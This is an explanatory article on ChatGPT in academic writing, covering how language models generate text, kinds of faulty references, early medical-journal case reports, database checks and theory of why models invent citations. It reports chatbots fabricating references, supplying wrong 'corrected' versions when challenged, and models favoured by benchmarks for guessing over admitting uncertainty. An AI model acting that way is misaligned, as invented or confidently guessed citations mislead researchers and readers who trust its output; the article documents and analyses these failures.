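# ChatGPT in academic writing: uses, bias, fabricated references and guidance for responsible use

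## How ChatGPT produces text and how a paper's references work

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed requests in fluent prose. The American company OpenAI released it in November 2022, and researchers soon began using it to correct the English in their papers, summarise other people's studies, suggest references and sometimes write whole passages. *ChatGPT applications in academic writing* (Liu, Kong and Merve, 2024) reviewed 327 publications on ChatGPT and writing that appeared between its release and May 2024.

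Much of the debate concerns the references in a scientific paper, which list the earlier works it cites. A chatbot can produce a convincing reference to a work that does not exist, and readers and editors mostly accept references without checking them.

### How a language model writes

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this training with the line "Mary had a little lamb". Given only "Mary", the model computes how likely various words are to follow. The training software compares this with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts numbers inside the model, called weights, so that "had" becomes a little more likely next time. The cycle then repeats with "Mary had". Developers run it over enormous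 collections of text, called training data.

ChatGPT produces text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A rare surname or a long string of digits usually takes several tokens, and the model predicts each one.

ChatGPT uses the same prediction to write, but with no correct answer to compare it against. The model computes probabilities for the token that follows the user's request. The software adds one of the likelier tokens to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. CSET gives the example of a sentence that breaks off just before the name of the actress who played Rose in *Titanic*. The most likely continuation is Kate Winslet's name, which is correct. But the procedure itself does not distinguish facts from phrases that are merely likely. The software does not always pick the most likely token, because that tends to make prose repetitive,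 so the same question can get different answers when asked again.

A model with only this training continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further, partly on material from human trainers, to turn it into a chatbot.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training data: public internet pages, material from partner organisations, and material from users, trainers and researchers. The company says it does not intentionally collect from sources it knows to be behind paywalls. Many journal articles are behind paywalls, so unless a partner supplied the full text, the model may have been trained only on an article's abstract or on other papers that cite it.

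OpenAI also states that a model keeps no copies of its training texts, only weights that those texts have shaped. However, a model can still reproduce word for word a string that occurs very often in training, such as a nursery rhyme or the title of a famous paper. An obscure article affects the weights much less, so a model asked for a reference to it may produce a plausible-looking string instead.

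### Answers with and without web search

In web search mode, ChatGPT retrieves pages before it answers. In late 2024, according to Popular Science's *Goodbye Google?*, OpenAI opened the tool to paying subscribers and promised it to everyone within months. Many early studies of ChatGPT's references therefore concern a program that wrote from its weights alone.

According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the user can switch search on, or ChatGPT may start it automatically when a question seems to need current information. The software typically rewrites the question as one or more short queries, sends them to search providers, and may send narrower ones after results come back. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. The first query covers CCR8 drug development in general, and a later one names a single compound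 and a conference. After searching, the model writes its answer with the retrieved text as input and attaches links.

A link to a page that ChatGPT retrieved is far better evidence that a work exists than a reference made only of predicted tokens. ChatGPT still writes its answer by prediction, though, so it can misstate the page or attach the link to a sentence that the page does not support. OpenAI warns that search results and citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and tells users to open the source.

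ChatGPT's answers with and without a web search appear in the same window, so a user who does not look for links may not notice which kind they received. It can also be unclear whether a writing tool from another company searches the web. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Web search*, describes search as a tool that the developer has to enable, so two products that run on the same model can differ in whether they look anything up.

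### What a reference contains and what it promises

Medical journals largely follow the reference style of the US National Library of Medicine. The library's style guide, *Citing Medicine* (Patrias, 2007), lists seventeen components for a journal article and marks thirteen as required, though several of these, such as a supplement number, apply only to some articles. A reader needs to recognise five groups of these components. The example below, from an Austin Peay State University student handout, cites a real paper about a soil bacterium that breaks down heme, the iron-bearing compound in blood.

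| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Authors | Puri S, O'Brian MR |
| Title | The hmuQ and hmuD genes from *Bradyrhizobium japonicum* encode heme-degrading enzymes |
| Journal | *Journal of Bacteriology*, shortened to J Bacteriol |
| Date and place | September 2006, volume 188, issue 18, pages 6476–82 |
| Identifiers | DOI 10.1128/JB.00737-06; PMID 16952937 |

An identifier is a code that points to one publication. A DOI (digital object identifier) can identify a work in any field, while a PMID is the number of a record in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. Patrias's list of components for printed journal articles does not include an identifier, so a correctly formatted reference may lack the part that is easiest to check.

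Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, authors must cite accurately and should be able to attest that each reference supports the statement beside it. They should verify references against PubMed or the original works, and they must check that they have not unknowingly cited a retracted article. Becker Medical Library's *January 2025 Scholarly Communications Round Up* (2025) lists the wording about references supporting statements among that month's changes.

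A reader may therefore expect that the cited work exists, that the printed details lead to it, and that it supports the claim it is cited for. Each expectation can fail separately, and each failure needs a different check. The examples below are all invented, though two misuse the real paper in the table.

A **fabricated reference** is a reference to a work that does not exist. An invented example is "Halvorsen T, Okafor PL. Heme turnover in drought-stressed soil bacteria. J Bacteriol. 2011;193(31):7702-9." The journal is real, the format is right and the subject suits the journal, but the article does not exist.

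A **misattributed reference** has an identifier or link that leads to a real but different work. In an invented example, a manuscript cites a trial of aspirin after hip replacement and gives the PMID 16952937, which is valid but belongs to Puri and O'Brian's paper on bacterial genes. Anyone who checks only that the number exists will miss the error.

An **unsupported citation** points correctly to a real work that does not say what the author cites it for. In an invented example, a review article states that iron tablets cure anaemia in pregnancy and cites Puri and O'Brian. The reference details are all correct, and the word "heme" makes the citation look somewhat plausible, but the study is about two bacterial genes and provides no evidence about pregnant women.

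Smaller errors, such as a wrong year or a misspelt name, are also common and much older than chatbots, but the reader can usually still find the work. Terms vary between studies. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses "ghost citation" for any reference that nobody can trace. This includes fabricated references but may also include an internal report that the public cannot see.

### What the databases can confirm

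Three databases are the main tools for checking that a reference is real. PubMed covers biomedicine and, according to the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE/PubMed Citations*, holds citations and abstracts but not full articles. Crossref is an organisation where publishers register DOIs, and its records contain the authors, title and journal they supplied. OpenAlex is a free index of scholarly works in all fields that combines records from Crossref, PubMed and other sources.

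Searching any of them can expose a fabricated reference, and comparing the record with the printed details can expose a misattributed one. Unsupported citations are harder to detect because somebody has to read the work. The abstract in PubMed helps, but ICMJE cautions that abstracts often differ from their articles.

A failed search does not prove that a reference is fabricated. Xu and colleagues ran an automatic check on papers from eight computer science conferences, and it flagged 2,530 references whose titles it could not match closely enough. People then searched by hand and found that 1,301 of these were valid, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. A reference that an automatic check cannot find may be fabricated, misspelt or missing from the index, so "unmatched" is the more cautious term. For example, the Austin Peay handout misspells "enzymes"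 as "ensymes" in the title of Puri and O'Brian's paper, and an exact search for the title as printed there would fail.

### From draft to print

A report of original research usually has an introduction, methods, results and discussion. Authors add references as they write, and they do not always check each one. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers, mostly in computing, and 39 of the 94 who gave usable answers admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

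The authors then submit the manuscript to a journal, where an editor may reject it at once or send it out for peer review. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* defines peer review as critical assessment by experts who are usually not on the journal's staff. ICMJE also acknowledges that the value of peer review is widely debated. The reviewers comment, the authors often revise, and the editor decides whether to publish. Editors need not follow the reviewers' advice, and they can reject a paper even after accepting it if doubts arise about its integrity. After publication, the paper enters databases and other researchers begin to cite it.

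Reviewers rarely check references one by one. Of the 30 reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected that a reference was fake. The sample is small and comes from one area of science, but respondents in such surveys tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share of reviewers who don't check thoroughly is unlikely to be much lower.

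This is largely because checking references takes time. A paper in these fields may have 30 to 50 references, and sixteen research assistants needed about a month to check the 2,530 flagged ones at least twice each, though these were the hardest cases. Another reason is that invented references, according to *Confabulated references in the age of AI*, usually combine the names of established researchers with plausible titles, so a reviewer who does not open a database has little reason to suspect them.

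In the same survey, 86 of 94 respondents held authors primarily responsible for the accuracy of citations. If an author relies on a chatbot and doesn't check its output, quite possibly nobody does. Once an error is in print, copying can spread it. Xu and colleagues found one machine-learning paper cited under the same wrong title in 16 papers, and the likely source was the "cite" button of a website that hosts conference papers, not a chatbot.

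### What writers hand over to a chatbot

How much this matters depends on what the chatbot is used for. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the trade body of academic publishers, sorts the uses of AI in manuscripts, including figures, data and code, into nine unranked classes by type of activity. The table below covers the uses that involve text and references, splits some of them further, and orders them roughly by how much of the content the AI produces.

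| Use | What the chatbot supplies | What can happen to references |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | Corrections to the author's sentences | Little, if the reference list stays out of the chat |
| Formatting references | A new layout for works the author has found | The model retypes each entry and may change a detail |
| Translation | The author's text in another language | A claim may shift in meaning; a title may change |
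| Rewording | New sentences for the author's points | A claim may drift from what the cited work supports |
| Summarising | An account of somebody else's work | The account may be wrong, which makes the citation unsupported |
| Literature search | Works to read or cite | All three faults, above all without web search |
| Drafting whole passages | Claims, wording and often the citations | All three faults, in text the author did not compose |

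Formatting references is hard to place in this order. It leaves almost no judgement to the chatbot, yet the chatbot handles every entry in the list. Ordinary reference software does the same job by rearranging stored fields, without prediction.

The STM Association classifies the use of a tool as language editing when it refines text that people mainly wrote, and as drafting when it significantly expands or rewrites the text or summarizes another publication. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a request to "improve this paragraph" can count as either, depending on how much the tool changes. The association leaves publishers to decide which uses to permit and which ones authors must declare. Journals hold the human authors responsible for whatever the chatbot supplies.

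People's actual uses span the range in the table. Among the 75 AI users in Xu and colleagues' survey, 35 used the tools to polish particular difficult paragraphs, 22 for almost every sentence and 17 only for final proofreading. Liu and colleagues' review covers the same range and adds uses that don't fit a single row, such as finding gaps in an argument or answering reviewers' comments. Some of the surveyed users also took a riskier approach to literature search, with 13 of the 75 having cited AI-suggested papers they hadn't read.

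## Early reports and editorials in medical journals, 2022–2023

Doctors and journal editors began to publish on ChatGPT within weeks of its release. Most gave opinions or described their own attempts to use it. *Exploring the role of ChatGPT in patient care* cites a count by Levin and colleagues, who found 42 articles in 26 journals from the first 69 days, only one of them a research article. *Should ChatGPT be considered a medical writer?* (Wattanapisit, Photia and Wattanapisit, 2023) reports that a PubMed search for "ChatGPT" returned 282 results on 20 April 2023 and 1,336 on 30 September.

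### ChatGPT as author

Some of the first papers listed a language model as an author, an idea slightly older than ChatGPT. In 2022 Almira Osmanovic Thunström had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, write a paper about itself and named it as first author. Osmanovic Thunström recounts the submission in *We Asked GPT-3 to Write an Academic Paper about Itself*. The journal's form required a surname, which was entered as "None", and the consent of all authors, so Osmanovic Thunström asked GPT-3, which answered yes. The abstract of the preprint, *Can GPT-3 write an academic paper on itself, with minimal human input?*, concludes that the benefits of letting GPT-3 write about itself outweigh the risks, though this conclusion carries little weight if GPT-3 wrote it.

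Salvagno, Taccone and Gerli (2023) tried something similar in *Can artificial intelligence help for scientific writing?*, published in *Critical Care*. They asked ChatGPT whether, "as an author!", it agreed to submit their paper, and it replied that it was neither a researcher nor an author. Both programs produced a likely reply to the question as typed, which was not consent or refusal in any useful sense.

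Zhavoronkov (2022) asked ChatGPT to write an exhaustive argument for taking rapamycin, modelled on Pascal's wager. Rapamycin is a drug that suppresses the immune system and extends the lives of mice, and Pascal's wager is the argument that believing in God is the better bet because the possible reward is infinite. The journal *Oncoscience* published ChatGPT's answer in December 2022 as *Rapamycin in the context of Pascal's Wager*. The article lists OpenAI as an affiliation alongside Zhavoronkov's own company, as it would a human co-author's employer.

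Zhavoronkov judged that ChatGPT had summarised the pros and cons correctly. The text is fluent, but within three paragraphs it describes the rewards as significant and the drawbacks as minimal, and then the reverse. It also omits the main difficulty with the analogy, which is that a longer life is a finite reward. The odds of benefit and harm therefore matter, as they would not if the reward were infinite, and the text estimates neither. ChatGPT's text contains no references, since all five in the article belong to the surrounding introduction, so this experiment could not reveal the problem of fabricated references that soon dominated the discussion.

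Two other papers lost their chatbot author within weeks. O'Connor (2022) published the editorial *Open artificial intelligence platforms in nursing education* with ChatGPT as second author. In February 2023 O'Connor issued a correction, whose wording the blog iLovePhD reprinted in *Correction*. ChatGPT did not qualify for authorship under the journal's rules, so O'Connor moved it to the acknowledgements, credited it with a "substantial contribution" to the writing, and took full responsibility for the content. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2022), in the preprint *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, tested the chatbot on questions from the US medical licensing exam and listed it third of twelve authors. The version published in *PLOS Digital Health* in February 2023 listed only the eleven people. Journals had by then begun to bar AI programs from bylines, as Sankaran (2023) reported in *Scientific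 journals ban ChatGPT use by researchers to author studies*.

ChatGPT wrote most of *ChatGPT and the Future of Medical Writing* (Biswas, 2023) but was not listed as an author. According to Orenstein (2023), Biswas, a radiologist in Memphis, put four questions to ChatGPT, edited the answers into the body of the paper and said so in the introduction. *Radiology* published the article with a commentary, *ChatGPT Is Shaping the Future of Medical Writing* (Kitamura, 2023), which notes that the headings are the prompts. ChatGPT also wrote the article's claim that such technology can "greatly improve the speed and accuracy of document creation", according to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Using ChatGPT*, from RSNA, the society of radiologists that publishes the journal. RSNA also printed a sample scan report that ChatGPT had drafted for Biswas. The first sentence describes a brain tumour as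 taking up contrast dye unevenly, but the third describes the uptake as even. Biswas acknowledged that some words were wrong but still thought the draft good enough to save time.

### The Cureus contest

The online medical journal *Cureus* invited entries for its *Call for Case Reports Contest Written with the Assistance of ChatGPT*. Case reports describe the illness and treatment of one or a few patients. Entries were due by 28 February 2023, and authors had to declare their use of ChatGPT in the acknowledgements, list it as a keyword and include two or three screenshots. The winner, chosen by a score based on readers' ratings, would get a year of editing services for up to three articles.

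Cureus called the contest a "Medical Journal Turing Test". In Turing's test, a judge has to tell a machine's answers from a person's, but here every reader knew that ChatGPT had helped. The contest could therefore show how authors used the program, but not whether readers could recognise its prose. While the ratings were open, Cureus expected to publish over 100 more entries within the month and asked readers whether the technology might lead "down a dangerous path". In its April newsletter, Cureus reminded authors that it would not accept a language model as a credited author.

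In *Integration and Assessment of ChatGPT in Medical Case Reporting*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024) identified 66 case reports in PubMed that had used ChatGPT up to the end of 2023. *Cureus* had published 63 of them, mostly in April and May. In 36 reports, the authors had asked ChatGPT for information, as if it were a search engine, and in 33 they had it generate content. Of the 32 reports that discussed its limitations, 23 mentioned inaccuracies, particularly in references, which were often fabricated. Because this is a count of reports that mentioned inaccuracies, it does not show what share of ChatGPT's references were false.

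Experiences varied with the task. In *ChatGPT: Friend or foe in medical writing?* (2023), a first-year medical student with no experience of case reports wrote one about a complex operation with ChatGPT's help, and the supervising authors called it a powerful tool. Buholayka and colleagues (2023), in *The Readiness of ChatGPT to Write Scientific Case Reports Independently*, gave ChatGPT a finished draft about a 65-year-old woman with a benign blood-vessel tumour and asked it, in five separate chats, to improve the draft. *Comparison of an AI-Generated Case Report With a Human-Written Case Report* lists the flaws they found, including wrong diagnoses and fabricated references.

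### Alkaissi and McFarlane's tests

The best-known response to the call was *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT*, by the New York physicians Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023). They were already working on two rare metabolic conditions, so they could check what the chatbot wrote against literature they knew.

They first asked ChatGPT for a short paragraph on how homocysteine causes osteoporosis. Homocysteine is an amino acid that builds up in the blood of people with homocystinuria, an inherited disorder, and weakens their bones. ChatGPT gave three mechanisms. The first two, which were right, were that homocysteine inhibits the cells that build bone and makes the cells that break it down overactive. The third involved osteocalcin, a bone protein that vitamin K helps to modify chemically after the cell has made it. ChatGPT wrote that homocysteine causes part of the damage by interfering with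 that modification.

ChatGPT's third mechanism falsely connected two true statements. A lack of vitamin K does leave osteocalcin unmodified, which researchers link to osteoporosis, and homocysteine can reduce the amount of osteocalcin the body makes. But homocysteine has nothing to do with the vitamin K step. A reader who checked the two statements separately would have found support for both.

The two physicians then asked for an explanation and for references to support the supposed link. ChatGPT supplied five, dated to the early 2000s. None of the titles existed, and every PMID belonged to an unrelated paper. They printed one example in full:

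| | Reference from ChatGPT | Paper that PMID 12352394 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| First author | Kallajoki M | Grubb RL 3rd |
| Title | Homocysteine and bone metabolism | Use of titanium staples during upper tract laparoscopic reconstructive surgery: initial experience |
| Journal | *Osteoporosis International* | *Journal of Urology* |
| Date | October 2002 | October 2002 |

ChatGPT gave Alkaissi and McFarlane fabricated references with real PMIDs that belonged to unrelated papers. When they asked for papers from the last ten years, it returned the same list with later years, again with the wrong PMIDs.

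For the second test, they asked ChatGPT for a short essay on liver involvement in late-onset Pompe disease, an inherited metabolic disorder. Doctors know that the severe infant form occasionally affects the liver, but nobody had reported this in the late-onset form, at least in English. ChatGPT wrote a confident essay anyway. They had chosen the topic because their own unpublished data hinted at a real connection, so the essay might turn out to be partly right. But ChatGPT had no published finding to base it on, and a reader would have taken it for established knowledge.

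Alkaissi and McFarlane also found ChatGPT useful for two tasks. When they read the literature themselves and supplied short notes on each source, it turned the notes into coherent prose. It also helped them find repeated PMIDs among the citations in their draft. ChatGPT failed when they directly asked it for the repeats, but it wrote a short Python program that found them, because code compares the numbers exactly and the model can only predict what a list of repeats would look like.

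### An editor checks five references

Robin Emsley, editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, was planning a study of how brain structure changes in patients who take antipsychotic drugs. In *ChatGPT: these are not hallucinations – they're fabrications and falsifications*, Emsley (2023) describes first asking ChatGPT for help with the method. Its suggestions were mostly sensible and rather mundane, and it responded to detailed questions about statistics with advice to consult a statistician.

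Problems began when Emsley asked ChatGPT which brain regions deserved attention. One suggestion, the thalamus, was unexpected, so Emsley asked for supporting literature and got five references, some attributed to established researchers in reputable journals. The first was a well-known study, but it did not focus on the thalamus and so did not support the suggestion. Emsley searched PubMed and Google Scholar by author, title and journal and could not find three of the other four. Searches by DOI led to unrelated publications.

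When Emsley told ChatGPT to check one of the faulty references, it returned an apology and a "correct" version that was also wrong. A third attempt was wrong too. Emsley also asked about familiar studies, including some of Emsley's own, and several answers were plainly false in ways that a database search would not expose.

Emsley then had ChatGPT write a 2,000-word editorial on its own use in schizophrenia research. The first version had no references, and it took several more requests before six appeared in both the text and the reference list. The first reference was inappropriate and the fifth did not exist.

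Emsley objected to the word "hallucination", which means a false perception, and preferred two terms that the US Office of Research Integrity uses for misconduct, "fabrication" (making up data or results) and "falsification" (distorting them). Emsley also accepted "confabulation" if one assumes no malice. The misconduct terms describe the output accurately but fit the program badly, because they are charges that a person must answer, in this case the author who publishes the reference without looking it up.

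Emsley's editorial rejects ChatGPT altogether as an aid to scientific writing. Alkaissi and McFarlane saw comparable failures but kept a narrower role for it, and much of the difference lies in who supplied the facts. Their successful uses started from papers they had read, whereas Emsley was looking for papers still to be read. RSNA quotes Kitamura's advice to use ChatGPT only on subjects one knows well, so that someone reviews the text critically. Emsley's case suggests that expertise alone is not enough, because Emsley, a specialist in the field, was excited to find five apparently overlooked studies and discovered the problem only by searching PubMed.

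### Fake references in a submitted manuscript

In those two cases, the people who asked for the references also checked them. *Medical Teacher*, however, received a submitted manuscript that contained fabricated references. Ken Masters of Sultan Qaboos University in Oman described the case in a 2023 commentary, which Kossoff (2024) summarises in *ChatGPT-Generated "Fake" References in Academic Manuscripts Is a Problem*.

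Masters described a manuscript about ChatGPT in healthcare that cited works older than ChatGPT, with no DOI, web address or other unique identifier. The dates were the stronger sign of fabrication, because a study of ChatGPT cannot predate the program. A general paper on AI in medicine can, however, so an editor still had to look the works up. Missing identifiers are weaker evidence because not all reference styles require them. Masters advised editors, reviewers and teachers to read reference lists as skeptically as a specialist would, search for a small sample of the works and report anything odd to the journal.

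Checking a random sample of references works well when many are fabricated, but less well when only a few are. In a list of 30 references, a random sample of five has about a 2% chance of missing every false one if half are false, and a more than 50% chance if only three are.

In *Response to "Medical Teacher's first ChatGPT's referencing hallucinations"*, Tay (2023), a medical educator, found it particularly useful that Masters had also printed the prompts that produced false information. Tay also worried that the reflective essays medical students must write for their portfolios looked the same whether the student or ChatGPT had written them.

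### Hopes and fears

Alongside the case reports, other authors argued about how ChatGPT would affect medical publishing. The best argument in its favour was that it could help researchers overcome the language barrier to publishing in English, since it reads and writes many languages. *Generating scholarly content with ChatGPT* (Liebrenz, Schleifer and colleagues, 2023) made this point in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *ChatGPT Utility in Healthcare Education, Research, and Practice* (Sallam, 2023) added that several publishers already sell English editing to authors, so help with wording is nothing new in principle.

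The counterargument accepted that the tool was worth having but held that its price might limit who could use it. Liebrenz and colleagues noted that OpenAI's leadership had called free use temporary, and that a paywall would favour institutions in rich countries. Salvagno and colleagues feared a similar gap between junior and senior researchers.

Salvagno and colleagues also reported from experience that ChatGPT saved time and was very effective at editing a finished manuscript, though not always satisfactory. They worried that researchers might use the saved time to publish far more without learning more, and that universities that count papers when they hire would reward this. MDedge's *Is ChatGPT a friend or foe of medical publishing?* relays a report that Biswas had used ChatGPT for 16 articles in four months and had published five of them in four journals. *Artificial Intelligence in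 Medical Writing*, from December 2025, still weighs the benefit for researchers who do not speak English against the risk of hasty publication.

Salvagno and colleagues argued that having software reword someone else's passage, without adding anything of one's own, breaches academic integrity even if no phrase survives. Plagiarism software that looks for matching phrases would miss such a passage. Their advice on recognising a chatbot's work was less reliable. They thought a very specific, highly technical paper was unlikely to come from a chatbot, but the ChatGPT paragraph on bone chemistry that Alkaissi and McFarlane had published days earlier was specific, technical and fluent. They also suggested, more plausibly, that detectors might flag papers by people writing in a second language, whose prose can be as plain as machine text.

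Liebrenz and colleagues worried about misinformation because false medical claims had spread widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. The concern about bias was more general. Salvagno and colleagues argued that without an expert's judgement a chatbot could amplify biases already in its data. Neither group gave an example of a biased passage.

Sallam systematically reviewed this literature, searching up to 16 February 2023. Of 280 records, 60 qualified, including 20 preprints and 19 editorials or letters. Of the 60, 51 described benefits of ChatGPT and 58 described concerns.

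| Topic | Records that mention it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Benefits for academic writing | 31 |
| Benefits for scientific research | 20 |
| Incorrect information | 20 |
| Risk of bias | 18 |
| Plagiarism | 14 |
| Faulty or inadequate references | 10 |
| Lack of transparency | 10 |
| Spread of misinformation | 5 |

These numbers measure which problems authors discussed, not how often those problems occurred. Authors mentioned bias nearly twice as often as faulty references, although faulty references were the problem that people had already documented.

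### What single cases can establish

One checked example is enough to prove that a failure happens, and anyone can look up PMID 12352394 in PubMed and find the paper on titanium staples. Individual cases also show how the failures differ. In *With great power comes great responsibility*, Mahmood, Khan and Hameed (2023) relay an analysis of fake references that combined real authors who had not written together, real journals with the wrong years, and mostly wrong page numbers. The identifiers in those references did not exist, whereas those that Alkaissi and McFarlane received did. The *Medical Teacher* manuscript had no identifiers, so no single check on them would have caught all three cases.

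These early reports do not establish how often ChatGPT fabricates references. People tend to write up surprising failures, and a user who received five sound references had little to report. The topics were also not typical, since Alkaissi and McFarlane chose late-onset Pompe disease because the published record was empty. The samples were also small. Even if each reference were an independent draw, five false references out of five would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate from about 48% to 100%. References in one answer are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Emsley cited three small counts by other researchers, and their results differed widely.

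Later researchers studied the fears they could measure. They counted how often chatbots invent references and searched published papers for those references. They also tested for bias, and studied whether chatbots help people writing in a second language and whether reviewers or detectors can recognise machine text. The fear about hiring is harder to test, because universities seldom publish how much a long list of papers helped a candidate.

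## Why a language model invents references

The references that ChatGPT gave Alkaissi and McFarlane looked right because references follow a standard layout. A model that has processed thousands of them learns where the year goes and how to shorten a journal's name, and the same rules work for papers that were not in its training data. Most of a reference's contents follow no rule, so nobody can work out from the title of Puri and O'Brian's paper that it starts on page 6476 or has two authors.

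Some details of a reference are partly predictable. Many journals publish one volume a year, so the volume follows from the year. PubMed numbers its records roughly in order, so the model may have learned which numbers go with which years without learning which paper has which number. That may explain why, in the example that Alkaissi and McFarlane printed, the fabricated article had the same date as the urology paper that its PMID belongs to, although a single match could be a coincidence.

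In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) calculated how often a model must get arbitrary facts wrong, even if every statement in its training data is true. Arbitrary facts are those that nobody can deduce from other facts, such as birthdays. Kalai and Vempala treat references as arbitrary too.

### A minimum error rate

Their result applies to a base model, which has had prediction training but no further training as a chatbot, and it depends on the model being calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Here, a language model is calibrated if the facts it writes with a given probability appear about that often in real text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why prediction training pushes a model toward calibration. If the model gave some group of statements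 too much probability overall, lowering that probability would improve its predictions, so training tends to lower it.

The next step is to estimate how much real text concerns facts missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised a simple method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, that uses the share of observations seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20 of the first 100 birds on a walk were each the only one of their species so far, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

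A calibrated model therefore gives about that share of its probability to claims that were absent from its training data. Training gives it no way to separate the true claims from the false ones, which are far more numerous. Each person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates, and a reference can be wrong in far more ways. Nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods, so the model's error rate is at least about the share of training mentions that concern a fact seen only once.

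Suppose that the training data contain 1,000 mentions of papers. A hundred well-known papers appear eight times each, and another 200 appear once each. Single mentions make up 20% of the total, so a calibrated base model that writes references in the same proportions as its training text would get about 20% of its references wrong. Two thirds of the papers appear only once, but the error rate is lower than that because those papers account for only a fifth of the mentions.

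Kalai and Vempala's simplest version of the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ one-off share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

Here n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact. The last term matters when n is small. In the example, with 1,000 documents, it is about 0.22, which is more than the one-off share of 0.20, so the theorem gives no guarantee. With a billion mentions, 200 million of them one-offs, the term shrinks to about 0.0002 and barely reduces the 20%.

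The 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". Its proof compares the model's errors in writing statements with its errors in classifying them as valid or false. The statements to classify are half valid and half random false ones, and the model accepts any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in classifying. On facts absent from the training data, the model classifies half the statements wrongly, so nearly everything it writes about them is false. They also showed that a calibrated method can get its error rate down to about the one-off share, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum under the same assumptions.

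### How well references fit the theory

Kalai and Vempala make several simplifying assumptions, including that documents come independently from a world that does not change. False statements in the training data would probably raise the error rate, but they concede that other features of real text, such as several facts in one document, might lower it. They also assume that the training data make no unseen fact much more likely than another. References do not fully fit this assumption, because a researcher who has published on heme is more likely to have written another paper on heme than one on hip replacement.

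Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, studied the relationship in experiments. Its exact coefficients varied a great deal with the type and size of the model and the data, so they kept to the qualitative relationship between errors, one-off facts and miscalibration. The 20% in the example therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for any particular chatbot.

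Kalai and Vempala themselves do not think their theorem explains invented references. People publish papers to get attention, so even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' web pages and CVs and in several indexes. If most papers are mentioned many times, the one-off share for references is low, and the theorem's lower bound on errors is also low. They suspected limited capacity instead, since a model's weights have to encode references along with everything else in its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues take much the same view in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), where they call a neural network less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data.

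This argument is convincing for titles and weaker for the rest of a reference. A CV or a news item may name a paper without its volume and pages, so those details appear less often than the title. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) tested a similar idea by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without web search, name five papers on each of twenty computer science topics, then checking all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper.

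Among the references to real papers, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of citations. Niimi estimated that GPT-4.1 began to reproduce entries from memory at about 90 citations and did so almost perfectly from about 1,250. Titles and first authors improved at lower citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volumes and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. The accuracy of the publication year bore no relation to citations, which Niimi attributes to the model guessing a plausible period for the topic. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and contained 2023 as its sample year. In the four errors that Niimi sets beside the real records, GPT-4.1 gave 2023 for papers published between 2020 and 2022.

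Some of Niimi's errors support the capacity explanation. For one of the most cited papers in the sample, GPT-4.1 gave most of the right authors but the wrong title. The title matched neither of two similarly named papers by the same lead author, and it included an added phrase typical of survey articles. The training data must have mentioned the real papers very often, so a shortage of mentions cannot be the cause. The model seems to have blended records that a database would have kept separate. The sample is small and covers one field, and citations are only a proxy for mentions in the training data, but the results suggest that scarcity and blending both contribute.

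### Tests that reward guessing

The minimum error rate may no longer apply after the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. A chatbot that answered "I don't know" whenever it was unsure would make few errors, though it would no longer be calibrated in the sense the theorem needs. This leaves open why chatbots so often answer even when they are unsure.

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

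In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

They also tested a safeguard on four models from different companies. Each model answered every question twice and compared its two answers, and the system declined to reply if they disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut the share of correct answers from 49% to 42%, while wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%. Most people who need a reference would prefer the version with the safeguard, but it ranks lower on accuracy.

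They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right. When they wrote the scoring rule into the questions, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models.

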